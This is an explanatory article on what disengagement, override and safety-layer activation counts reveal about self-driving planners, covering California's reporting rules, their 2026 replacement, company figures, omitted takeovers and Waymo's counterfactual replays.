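# What disengagement and override counts say about the quality of a driving planner

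## What is counted when a self-driving system is overridden?

A self-driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car in traffic without human help. Its planner chooses the car's path and speed. Engineers may write the planner as a set of rules, train it on recordings of human driving, or combine the two. During development, and in many designs long after, a trained person in the driver's seat, a fault detector or a second piece of software can take control. An override is any event in which something other than the planner takes control of the car.

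California required companies testing self-driving vehicles there to report one type of override from 2014 until new rules replaced the reports in 2026. Engineers count other types for their own use. Fewer overrides may mean better driving, but that depends on which types are counted.

### From the sensors to the brakes

A self-driving system starts with data from its sensors. The American robotaxi company Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the shape of the scene, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds through rain and fog. Perception software combines the sensor signals into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed, and prediction software estimates where each object will go next.

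The planner uses this to produce a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from the self-driving company Motional that plans eight seconds ahead. The team wanted a new plan at least ten times a second, so they ruled out every version that took more than 100 milliseconds. A controller then turns the trajectory into steering and braking. Not every car separates these stages so clearly (Waymo has merged many specialised modules into a few large models), but the order of events is much the same.

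Many designs insert a safety layer between planner and controller: software that checks each proposed command and replaces or alters those that fail. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes one placed beneath a planner that learned from 300 hours of human driving. A short list of hand-written tests checks whether the car can physically follow the planned trajectory, whether the trajectory runs a red light, ignores a right of way or leaves the road, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. A trajectory that passes goes straight to the controller. When one fails, the layer generates alternatives that hold speed, keep distance or stop hard, discards any that fail the same tests, and executes the one closest to the planner's original. Waymo also has a separate layer of this kind, though its version is partly learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably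 Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) places it directly after the generative model that proposes trajectories.

Safety filters for learned controllers in general have the same parts as those in cars. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor, a fallback and a rule for switching between them. The monitor computes a number Δ for the current state and the proposed command. If Δ > Δ_min, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the fallback's command replaces it.

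In driving, the margin Δ is how far the car is from a trigger condition or a collision, measured in metres, seconds or units of braking. The trigger condition is the measurable limit, here Δ_min, that makes the layer act when it is crossed. The term also covers limits that make an event reportable to a regulator. An activation is any occasion when the layer replaces or alters the planner's command.

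A safety driver, called a "test driver" in California's rules, is the trained person in the driver's seat of a test car who must take over when needed. A car with nobody in that seat may still have a remote assistant. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's testing permits, and under its *Order to Adopt*, a remote assistant can send a stuck car information, advice or a revised goal but does not steer it. This help leaves the self-driving mode on, so it does not add to a count of people taking the wheel.

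A self-driving system operates within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours the company designed it for. At the edge of that domain, the car has to hand over control or stop, even if it was driving well.

### One cut-in

A test car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) when a car travelling at 15 metres per second pulls into its lane 15 metres ahead. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is 15 / 5 = 3 seconds. Headway, the gap divided by the test car's own speed, is 15 / 20 = 0.75 seconds. If the test car brakes at once, it can avoid contact by slowing gently, at a little over 0.8 metres per second squared.

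When another car cuts in, the planner usually responds without the driver's help, so no override is logged. A planner with good predictions may slow down before the other car crosses the line. Tomov and colleagues tested a learned driving policy whose inputs covered only its own car and the car directly ahead. It drove timidly, and they think this was probably because it had no information about a car in the next lane until that car was already in front.

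Now suppose the planner brakes late. The safety driver presses the pedal, the self-driving mode switches off, and a human in the car drives. That is a disengagement. (The definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* was narrower, and covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required.)

A takeover can begin before the system disengages, and the danger can grow afterward. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected takeovers from cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which controls speed and steering while the driver stays responsible. Their drivers were not safety drivers in robotaxis, so the figures carry over only loosely. In takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases, though the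 median lead was just 0.08 seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead at disengagement. In 78.5 percent of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

The system can also hand back control itself. If the radar briefly loses the new car and a self-check flags the fault, an alarm sounds and the safety driver takes the wheel. This is also a disengagement, although no human decided that one was necessary. Test drivers responded to such alarms in 0.84 seconds on average, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet's summary of Google's first report to California. In that time, the gap in this example shrinks from 15 metres to under 11. If the driver does not respond, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires the car to be able to stop by itself, according to the copy on the industry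 site MarkLines.

The safety layer may brake instead. The self-driving mode stays on, nobody touches the controls, and the passengers may feel only a firmer slowing than usual. Whether this counts as an activation depends on the layer's trigger condition. Vitelli and colleagues test for both time to collision and headway in their layer. When they score simulated drives, they record a close call if time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds or headway below 1 second. Suppose one layer used only the headway limit as its trigger and another used only the time-to-collision limit. The first would activate as soon as the other car cut in, because the headway is then 0.75 seconds. If the planner didn't brake, the second would activate a second and a half later, when the gap had shrunk to 7.5 metres. If the planner braked at 2 metres per second squared from the start, the second layer would never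 activate, so the same drive would produce one activation with the first layer and none with the second.

Activations can also be common. When Vitelli and colleagues drove their system for more than 150 miles around downtown San Francisco with safety drivers aboard, the layer had control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. A single cut-in can produce two log entries if the layer brakes hard and the jolt prompts the safety driver to take over.

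### The rate and its inverse

To compare cars that cover different distances, engineers use the number of events per 1,000 miles. For disengagements, the inverse is miles per disengagement, which is self-driven miles divided by the number of disengagements.

Suppose two test cars each drive 1,000 miles, one with 1 disengagement and the other with 10. Their rates are 1 and 10 per 1,000 miles, and their miles per disengagement are 1,000 and 100. Together they have 11 disengagements in 2,000 miles, which is 5.5 per 1,000 miles, or about 182 miles per disengagement. Averaging the two rates gives the correct 5.5 because the cars drove equal distances, but averaging their miles per disengagement gives 550, about three times the correct figure. Miles per disengagement is also undefined for a car with no disengagements. It has still been the metric best known to the public. *Certified Control* (2021)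 cites "miles between disengagements" as the metric that showed how short a distance the cars could go without human help.

### Why count overrides at all

Overrides are counted because crashes are rare. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, and *Certified Control* cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate is lower. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) get a lower figure of 30 million miles from a rougher calculation, a million hours at 30 miles per hour. Waymo had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. A company with ten test cars will not get near these distances, and it would rewrite its software many times while trying.

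Overrides are much more frequent than crashes, so counting them can give an earlier signal. At ten disengagements per 1,000 miles, a small fleet records a hundred in 10,000 miles, and a team can see within weeks whether the latest version of the planner has more or fewer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that disengagements should become less frequent if the learned parts of a system improve with testing, as had been happening. A fall does not imply a safer car, but the frequency is useful for planning tests and as an input to finer analysis.

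Overrides also help engineers find faults, and for that purpose the total hardly matters. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) reports that after a disengagement, test crews at the chipmaker Nvidia must fill in a survey on the reasons for it and the comfort of the ride before the car can return to self-driving mode.

The early-signal argument holds only if fewer near misses mean fewer crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted this from the start because they thought the link was likely to break down in difficult, rare cases, which matter most once the easy ones are solved.

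### A caught error, or a fact about the catcher

An override may result from a planner error, in which case the count measures the planner's quality, though imperfectly. It may instead depend on how nervous the safety driver was, how strict the company's instructions were, or where an engineer had set the trigger for an automatic override.

Some evidence supports the second reading. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), an automated analysis of disengagement reports, found that test drivers had started more than 80 percent of the disengagements, out of discomfort with a manoeuvre or as a precaution. California's DMV dropped the reports in 2026 because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department said it wanted data on performance problems, not on operational decisions or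 cautious practice. Neither point settles the matter, since a driver may dislike a manoeuvre because it is bad.

The count includes at least two kinds of event, necessary overrides and false alarms, in which no override was needed. It leaves out missed events, which are dangerous moments in which the driver did not override. Suppose a planner gets into 2 dangerous moments per 1,000 miles, the safety driver catches 90 percent of them, and the driver also takes over 8 times when nothing would have happened. The count is 0.9 × 2 + 8 = 9.8 per 1,000 miles. Halving the dangerous moments would be a great improvement, but it would lower the count only to 8.9. If the planner stayed the same but the driver grew tired and caught only half the dangerous moments, the count would drop to 9.0, so the two cases would look almost identical in a log. If the driver instead learned to relax and had half as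 many false alarms, the count would fall to 5.8 with no change to the planner.

These numbers are invented. The real split between caught errors and false alarms is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the override. Once the safety driver has braked for the cut-in, for example, nobody can observe whether the planner would have braked. Counterfactual simulation tries to estimate the outcome by replaying a logged override in a simulator with the planner left in control.

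Replaying the recorded traffic is not enough to judge whether an override was needed because, as Waymo points out, the recorded vehicles don't react to anything the simulated car does. Tomov and colleagues found the same flaw in their own tests, where a simulated car that drove slightly slower than the recorded one could be hit from behind. They kept their runs to 20 seconds and treated rear collisions with caution. Simulators with reactive traffic avoid the problem but need a model of how other drivers behave. Whether the safety driver really had to brake may then depend on how quickly the simulated car ahead speeds up after it cuts in.

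## What did California make companies report, and what did the reports show?

California's DMV regulates self-driving cars under a 2012 state law. Starting in 2014, its rules required every company with a testing permit to file a yearly report of its disengagements, which the DMV published.

### The rule in force from 2014

California required companies to report disengagements. The law defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode either after a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the safety driver to take manual control immediately.

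In the cut-in example, the alarm for a lost radar signal falls under the first part of the definition, and the safety driver braking because the planner braked late falls under the second. A driver who switches off autonomous mode at the end of a shift falls under neither. California's figures never included activations, because activations leave autonomous mode on.

The second part of the rule leaves open what safe operation requires, and the department described the rule differently at different times. California DMV's press release *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) attributed the takeovers to "technology failures or safety concerns". A year later, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) attributed them to "technology failures or other concerns". When it explained the repeal, the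 California DMV described the old rule as covering any deactivation of the self-driving mode, even a routine or precautionary one. Suppose a driver brakes out of unease at the cut-in although the planner has already begun to slow. A company that followed the legal text strictly could leave this takeover out, while one that followed the department's last description would report it.

The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and reports were due on 1 January. The first period was longer, and Google's report for it covered 24 September 2014 to 30 November 2015, according to Automotive Fleet. Eleven companies held permits by then, and seven of them had to file in the first round: Volkswagen/Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Google, Delphi, Tesla, Bosch and Nissan. Google separately reported 69 occasions when a test driver decided to take over for safety.

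Companies did not have to report driving on private roads, outside California or in simulation. They also did not have to report tests of systems below Level 3 on SAE International's driving automation scale, such as Level 2 driver assistance. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked.

The exemption with the largest effect was for deployment. A company needs a deployment permit to offer its cars to the public, and the California DMV did not require disengagement reports for driving under one. Three companies held such permits in January 2025. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have required companies to report disengagements in deployed cars from July 2025. The exemption was still in place in February 2026, so the bill evidently never took effect.

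The reported mileage included tests without a safety driver. The California DMV attributed 552,895 of the 4,498,066 test miles in the year to November 2024, about 12 percent, to cars in fully autonomous mode. Nobody is in the driver's seat of these cars to take over, so a fault that would otherwise be reported as a disengagement can lead to a crash. The California State Assembly gives the example of a Pony.ai car whose self-driving system turned off after software errors, and which soon hit barriers in the roadway. When the DMV reinstated Pony.ai's permit, it required a safety driver.

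### The yearly figures

The DMV maintained that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but journalists used them that way. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* called them one of the few metrics for comparing the leaders, since there were no federal rules. Claims Journal (2020) gave the 2019 miles per disengagement for Waymo and for Cruise, the robotaxi company backed by General Motors. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, did the same for 2020. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021) gives the total mileage for that year. The Waymo figure for 2023 comes from counts and miles in the trade publication The Robot Report, and the figures for Nuro, which develops self-driving software, come from the advocacy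 group Consumer Watchdog.

| Year to 30 November | Test miles, all companies | Miles per disengagement, selected companies | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 2.88 million | Waymo 13,219; Cruise 12,221 | VentureBeat; Claims Journal |
| 2020 | nearly 2 million | Waymo 29,945; Cruise 28,520 | CollisionWeek; Crowe |
| 2023 | over 9 million | Waymo at most 22,900 | California DMV; The Robot Report |
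| 2024 | 4,498,066 | Nuro 2,044 | California DMV; Consumer Watchdog |
| 2025 | over 9 million | Nuro 646 | California DMV; Consumer Watchdog |

The mileage rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with driving quality. It dropped by about 800,000 miles in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. It halved between 2023 and 2024, after the state suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023. Cruise had the largest test fleet in California, with 510 of 1,603 vehicles. Nine companies that reported for 2024 had stopped testing and left the program, and 20 permit holders had not tested on public roads that year.

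In 2020, Waymo's miles per disengagement rose by a factor of 2.27 and Cruise's by 2.33. Both companies may have improved that much, but it is a little suspicious that two separate systems improved by almost the same factor in a year when the pandemic also changed traffic.

Waymo's later figures are harder to interpret. In 2023 its cars drove 4,858,890 miles with 212 disengagements, or about 22,900 miles per disengagement. If some of those miles were driverless, the figure for cars with a safety driver was lower. Either way, it was below the 2020 figure of 29,945 miles.

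The DMV published the last annual report, covering December 2024 to November 2025, on 20 February 2026. Waymo reported 3,346,708 miles and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported 1,213,646. The disengagement counts, which are unconfirmed, were 174 for Waymo and 20 for Zoox, or roughly one every 19,200 miles and one every 60,700 miles. If Waymo's count is right, its cars drove about a third fewer miles between disengagements than in 2020.

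Waymo's planner is unlikely to have become a third worse over the years in which the company built a commercial service with nobody at the wheel. The deployment exemption may help explain the decline. Once a company trusts its cars on a set of streets and moves them into commercial service, those miles no longer appear in the reports. Safety drivers then spend more of their time where the company is still unsure, such as in new areas or new vehicles. It isn't possible to tell from the reports alone how much of Waymo's decline comes from this.

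Nuro's figures moved the most. It drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements in 2024, and 157,561 miles with 244 in 2025. Its rate went from 0.49 to 1.55 per 1,000 miles, more than three times as high. Consumer Watchdog published the comment that the data "isn't exactly a vote of confidence" for the new robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. That is a reasonable worry, and a company whose rate triples should be able to explain why. But Nuro's planner may have become worse, or the company may have put the same software into a different car, taken it to harder streets, or told its drivers to step in sooner. (How far chance alone can move such rates is a separate matter.)

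Adding the companies' figures together doesn't help much either. Waymo, Zoox and Nuro account for about 4.7 million of the more than 9 million miles in 2025. Smaller competitors probably didn't drive the other four million or more, since Consumer Watchdog counted Nuro among the companies with the most miles. Much of that remaining mileage may have come from driverless tests. If so, dividing all the miles by all the disengagements would include miles driven with no safety driver to take over.

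### What the companies gave as causes

The reports also described the circumstances of each disengagement, and here they come closer to the planner. In one early report Waymo assigned 63 disengagements to six causes, which The Robot Report listed:

| Stated cause | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Unwanted manoeuvre | 19 |
| Perception discrepancy | 16 |
| Hardware discrepancy | 13 |
| Software discrepancy | 9 |
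| Wrong prediction of other road users | 5 |
| Reckless road user | 1 |

The Robot Report attributed 98.4 percent of the disengagements to technology, all except the one caused by a reckless road user. That is fair for the whole car but less informative about the planner, because only the 19 unwanted manoeuvres, 30 percent of the total, point to the planner's choices. If Waymo had fixed every perception and hardware fault and left its planner unchanged, the count would have dropped from 63 to 34.

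Even the 19 may not all be planner errors. "Unwanted manoeuvre" describes what the car did, and a car can swerve because its planner chose badly or because its perception software detected an obstacle that wasn't there. The planner may also be partly at fault in the five wrong predictions, because a more cautious planner might have left enough room for the prediction to be wrong.

The companies wrote these descriptions in their own terms, so anyone comparing them has to sort the text first. The 2021 analysis that found test drivers had started more than 80 percent of disengagements used language-processing software to sort it. Starting with the 2023 reports, companies had to state whether the driver or the system had initiated each disengagement, which made part of that sorting unnecessary.

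The first such figures roughly match the earlier estimate. Waymo reported 191 disengagements by the safety driver and 21 by the system, so drivers initiated 90 percent of them. Apple, which was then testing its own self-driving cars, reported 2,391 by the driver and 803 by the system, or 75 percent by drivers. Zoox reported only four disengagements, all by the driver.

A high share of driver takeovers may reflect nervous drivers or a system that seldom notices its own mistakes. Apple's larger share of system-initiated disengagements is also ambiguous, since it may reflect a fault-prone car or one with thorough self-checks. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to know what the car was about to do in each case, but the initiator column records only who or what triggered the disengagement.

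### What replaced the reports

The DMV opened a draft of new rules for comment in April 2025, revised it twice over the following winter, and announced its adoption on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Four new reports replace the disengagement report. Companies still file crash reports, now in the federal format.

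A system failure is a malfunction, in the self-driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This includes malfunctions that degrade the system's driving without stopping it. The company must report every instance in which a test driver took over in response to a system failure, whatever a simulation predicts about the outcome. For each, the California DMV requires the date, time, location to four decimal places of a degree (about 11 metres in latitude), and a cause from a fixed list that includes software, hardware, other road users, weather, construction and loss of communication. The company must also explain the cause in language a non-technical person can follow.

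An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. Companies must report how long the car was stopped, what they tried before a person moved it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another. Under this definition, a car that a remote assistant frees with advice alone would not count, although the required details include "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one possible outcome.

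The third report covers cases where the self-driving system braked harder and longer than set thresholds on roads with a posted limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The company reports how far away the object that triggered the braking was, how fast the car was closing on it, and what kind of object the system perceived. One permitted answer is "no recognized object", so the data could show how often cars brake hard for nothing. The fourth report gives the miles each car drove in self-driving mode, which makes it possible to calculate per-mile rates from the other three.

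Which reports a company owes depends on its permit, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

| Report | Tests with a safety driver | Driverless tests | Deployed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | monthly | none | quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilisations | none | monthly | quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | monthly | monthly | none |
| Miles travelled | monthly | monthly | quarterly |

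At Levels 4 and 5, the car must reach a safe stop without a person's help. Unlike the old rules, the new ones apply to commercial service, but only in part, because companies do not have to report hard braking when a robotaxi is carrying paying passengers.

The cut-in example shows how the change could reduce information about the planner. A takeover after the radar alarm is reportable under both the old rule and the new one. But suppose every component works, the planner brakes too late, and the safety driver steps in. The second part of the old rule clearly covered this case. Under the new rule it may go unreported, because nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense and the driver did the braking, not the self-driving system. A company could still classify the late braking as degraded performance and report it. Whether companies will do so depends on how they and the department interpret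 the word "malfunction".

The old reports left out hard braking by the car's own safety layer. The new rules count it as a braking event if the road and the force of the braking qualify, so some of the layer's activations will enter California's data for the first time. However, the report need not say whether the planner or the safety layer ordered the braking, so the data will mix the two kinds of braking.

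### The reasons, and who wanted the change

The California DMV had judged the old reports uninformative about safety, but the proposal to use system failures instead came from outside stakeholders. According to the department, they argued that companies would otherwise be burdened with over-reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The April 2025 draft defined system failures only in the part on deployed cars, and a later revision added the term to the testing rules.

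The department does not name these stakeholders, but companies had long made the same complaint. Claims Journal noted in 2020 that the companies publishing the numbers were also questioning their value. Waymo had already said by then that the reports no longer reflected its whole testing program. Companies have an interest in dropping a metric that can embarrass them, as it did Nuro in 2025. Their complaint is also reasonable, since most of Waymo's driving had moved outside the reports, and a company that encourages its drivers to take over early looks worse for doing so.

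But the argument from routine takeovers assumes that someone can tell the routine ones from the others. The old definition already excluded takeovers that neither a failure nor safety had prompted. If companies reported them anyway, the department could have enforced that definition or made companies label each event. Counting only malfunctions removes many false alarms, but it also removes takeovers that expose bad decisions by a system that hasn't malfunctioned. Those were the most useful entries in the old reports for anyone interested in the planner.

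Consumer Watchdog could divide Nuro's published miles by its disengagements and see that the company, which was preparing a robotaxi, had fallen from 2,044 to 646 miles per disengagement. Outsiders lose that measure, and although they will be able to do the same calculation with system failures, the result will depend on what Nuro classifies as a malfunction.

Local governments have focused instead on driverless cars that block streets and emergency crews. They were among the supporters of Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), its provisions include notice to local governments when a whole fleet fails, penalties for blocking emergency operations, and expanded reporting. Most of it becomes operative on 1 July 2028. A fire chief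 would probably find the number of immobilised cars more useful than the old disengagement count, which came from cars with a driver aboard who could move them.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a self-driving car break a traffic law may issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority. These notices come from outside the companies, unlike the figures in the old disengagement reports, which the companies supplied themselves. However, officers will see only a small part of the driving.

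### When the new data begin

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, but the four reports became mandatory only on 26 August. Companies with deployed cars had to file their first quarterly reports by 30 September. The department does not appear to have published any of the figures yet.

Almost nine months of testing also seem to be missing from both the old and new series. The last disengagement report covered testing through 30 November 2025. The next would have been due in January 2027, after the repeal, and the monthly reports began at the end of August 2026. Even without the gap, nobody could combine the two series into one trend, because a disengagement and a system failure are different events.

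The department's summary of the new rules includes no limit on any of these counts, such as a maximum rate of failures or hard braking. To move from tests with a safety driver to driverless tests, and then to commercial service, a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase (500,000 for heavy vehicles) and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

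The department took its strongest recent action in response to individual incidents, barring Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the company's robotaxis had entered an active construction closure on US 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The cars had no safety driver who could disengage the system, and a car that drives on through a closure is not immobilised and may not brake hard. Of the new reporting channels, a police officer's notice is the most likely to have recorded such an incident.

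## Which takeovers end up in the count?

California published the lists of disengagements that companies sent it, and each company decided for itself which takeovers met the legal definition. Outsiders rarely had anything to check the lists against, but in November 2017 several people happened to see safety drivers take over from Cruise cars.

### Takeovers that outsiders saw

On 22 November 2017, someone in San Francisco posted on Twitter that a Cruise car had run a red light. According to the company's account in Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, the light turned red while the car was on the crosswalk, and the safety driver took manual control and drove through the intersection to avoid blocking pedestrians. Cruise's report for 2017 listed four disengagements in November, but not this one. Cruise told the reporter it left this takeover out because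 it was neither for immediate safety nor after a system failure, the only two kinds it said California asked companies to report.

Six days after the Pickle incident, Cruise gave journalists rides. A Reuters account carried by Insurance Journal (2017) describes a 2.2-mile trip that took about 15 minutes, at no more than 20 miles per hour. The car stopped several times beside traffic cones or behind double-parked vehicles and got past them by itself. Then it came to a taco truck where construction workers were ordering lunch, and waited for more than a minute until the safety driver switched off the system and took the wheel. A GM spokesperson said the system had worked as intended, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Self-Driving Bolt Gets Publicly Stumped By Taco Truck*.

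Cruise left this takeover out of its report too. *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* (Niedermeyer, 2018) pointed out that Cruise also left out one behind a bus on the same day and two more from 30 November, which a Morgan Stanley research letter had described. Counting Pickle's, Cruise omitted five witnessed takeovers from a month in which it reported four.

Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Need Humans Less and Less, California Data Shows* quotes Cruise's claim that its November rate was equivalent to driving from San Francisco to Detroit and back, roughly 4,800 miles, for each disengagement. Counting nine disengagements instead of four would have cut that distance to about 2,100 miles. The true number of omitted takeovers was probably higher, since outsiders saw only a tiny part of Cruise's driving.

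Cruise's reading of the rule is defensible. One test in the law was whether safe operation required the driver to take control immediately, and a car standing still behind a truck puts nobody in immediate danger. It is harder to say whether the technology had failed. Niedermeyer inferred that Cruise saw no failure because the car was still planning its next move when the driver stepped in, and he asked how long a car could stand motionless on a public road before that counted as a failure. Cruise reported no disengagements from technology failure in 2017, so by its own account all 105 that year were takeovers for safety.

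This omission matters for judging the planner, because the taco truck takeover is a very clear example of a planner's limits. The car found no way around an obstacle that the driver passed within moments, and there is no sign that a sensor failed or a computer crashed.

An earlier and more serious allegation concerned Cruise, which reported six "qualifying" disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco for November 2016. A person involved in the testing told the news site The Information that a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, within several dozen miles. If "several dozen" meant 50, Cruise's cars would have had around 200 such disengagements over the distance it reported. The allegation comes from one anonymous source, and Cruise declined to explain what "qualifying" meant.

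Other companies counted differently. According to Jalopnik, Nissan did not count switching off the system at the start or end of a drive, while Nvidia did. According to *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, a 4brad post by the self-driving commentator Brad Templeton, Apple first reported every type of disengagement, including those from ordinary software warnings, then switched partway through a reporting year to significant ones only. Its numbers became much better. Apple may also have improved its cars over those months, but a reader can't separate the two effects from the annual total.

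The wording of the reports made it hard to spot differences in which takeovers companies counted. The law firm Fenwick (2020) noted that the Toyota Research Institute described nearly all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a phrase that could cover any kind. Other companies listed "planned testing disengagements", which may have been deliberate tests of a fault or cases where the company expected immature software to need help.

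Even the part of the rule about detected failures left teams room for choice. Self-driving software constantly tests itself and produces many warnings, most of them harmless. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (4brad, 2022), Templeton points out that each team decides which warnings are serious enough for the software to hand control to the driver. A team that raises this threshold records fewer failures with the same planner and sensors. Templeton's rule of thumb was that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were probably trying to count only true safety events, while those below might not be.

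According to the car site The Drive, the DMV asked eight companies to clarify their 2017 reports, and Waymo disclosed in its reply that one of its cars had failed to see a signal forbidding a right turn on red. But the department was asking about events already on the lists. Only a witness could have alerted it to takeovers that a company had left off.

### Replaying a takeover

Many takeovers are precautionary, because companies train their safety drivers to act before they are sure. Companies can sort these takeovers afterward with counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. For its first report to California, Google simulated the 69 takeovers its drivers had made for safety and judged that 13 would otherwise have ended in contact with something. It reported all 69. If it had reported only those 13, its count of safety takeovers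 would have been 81 percent lower for the same driving.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, formerly Google's car project, simulates what would have happened without the takeover. The simulator runs the self-driving software on the recorded sensor data, starting from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and computes where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. For the published results, the team used the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would have made the results look too good, because Waymo's engineers had already learned from those takeovers.

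The simulator then compares the car's hypothetical path with everyone else's recorded path. If they never overlap, the takeover counts as one without contact. An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision, because recorded traffic cannot react to the replayed car. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never brakes. In the replay, the self-driving car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it.

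When the paths overlap, the team therefore replaces the other road user's recorded path with a modelled one, in which the road user brakes or swerves within human limits after a response time. Waymo calibrated its proprietary models on real collisions and near-collisions, and built separate ones for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. If the paths still touch, the team records a simulated contact and estimates its severity from the object, impact speed and angle.

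The response time can decide the outcome. Suppose two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 20 metres per second, and the front car brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. If the follower brakes equally hard after 0.8 seconds, it stops 4 metres short of the front car. If it brakes after 1.2 seconds, it hits the front car at about 7 metres per second. Both response times are plausible for a human driver. Waymo's published results come from deterministic models, which give a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a probabilistic method could capture the range of human responses, but they chose a deterministic one because it is simpler and more transparent.

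The team also applies its models only after finding an overlap, so modelling can remove a contact from the list but cannot add one. For example, a safety driver might swerve and startle the driver of the next car into braking. The replay keeps the braking but not the swerve that caused it. If the braking leaves enough extra room to prevent an overlap, the takeover counts as harmless and the team never models the other driver. It is unknown how often this happens, but it may be rare because the replays last only seconds.

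Some of Waymo's assumptions count against the company. Late one night, a car driving in the wrong lane came toward a Waymo, and the safety driver took over. In the replay, the Waymo brakes to a full stop. The team assumed that the other driver was impaired or very tired and would not have reacted, so the replay ends with a 29-mile-per-hour impact, one of the most severe in the data. If the team had modelled an attentive driver, the replay might have ended in a near miss.

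Schwall and colleagues analyzed 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and found 47. Of these, 18 were real and 29 came from simulating what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. In two of the 29, there was also a real contact after the takeover, but the team counted the simulated one because it was worse. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

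Some of these contacts are very slight. In one replay, a car swerves in front of the Waymo and brakes hard, though the road ahead of it is clear. The simulated Waymo brakes fully but still touches the car at a relative speed of 1 mile per hour. With slightly better brakes in the simulator, this contact would not have been on the list.

Waymo did not publish the total number of disengagements behind these results, but it can be estimated. More than 99.9 percent led to no simulated contact, and at least 27 led to contact. If both figures cover the same miles, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. In California in the same year, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles, a rate at least 58 times lower. The roads were different, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition. Schwall and colleagues count every time the self-driving mode goes off, and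 they note that California counts only certain safety-relevant disengagements.

The same Phoenix driving therefore gives one disengagement every 226 miles or fewer, or one simulated contact every 210,000 miles. Both figures are legitimate, but neither is obviously the right one for judging the planner. The disengagement count includes ends of shifts and false alarms. The contact count leaves out the taco truck, where the car would have stood safely still for as long as the simulation ran, and a car that weaves out of its lane when nobody is alongside. Templeton would count dangerous acts, excessive caution and cases of blocked traffic separately. He added that without audits it would still be hard to ensure that everyone measured the same way.

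### Miles that the rule did not reach

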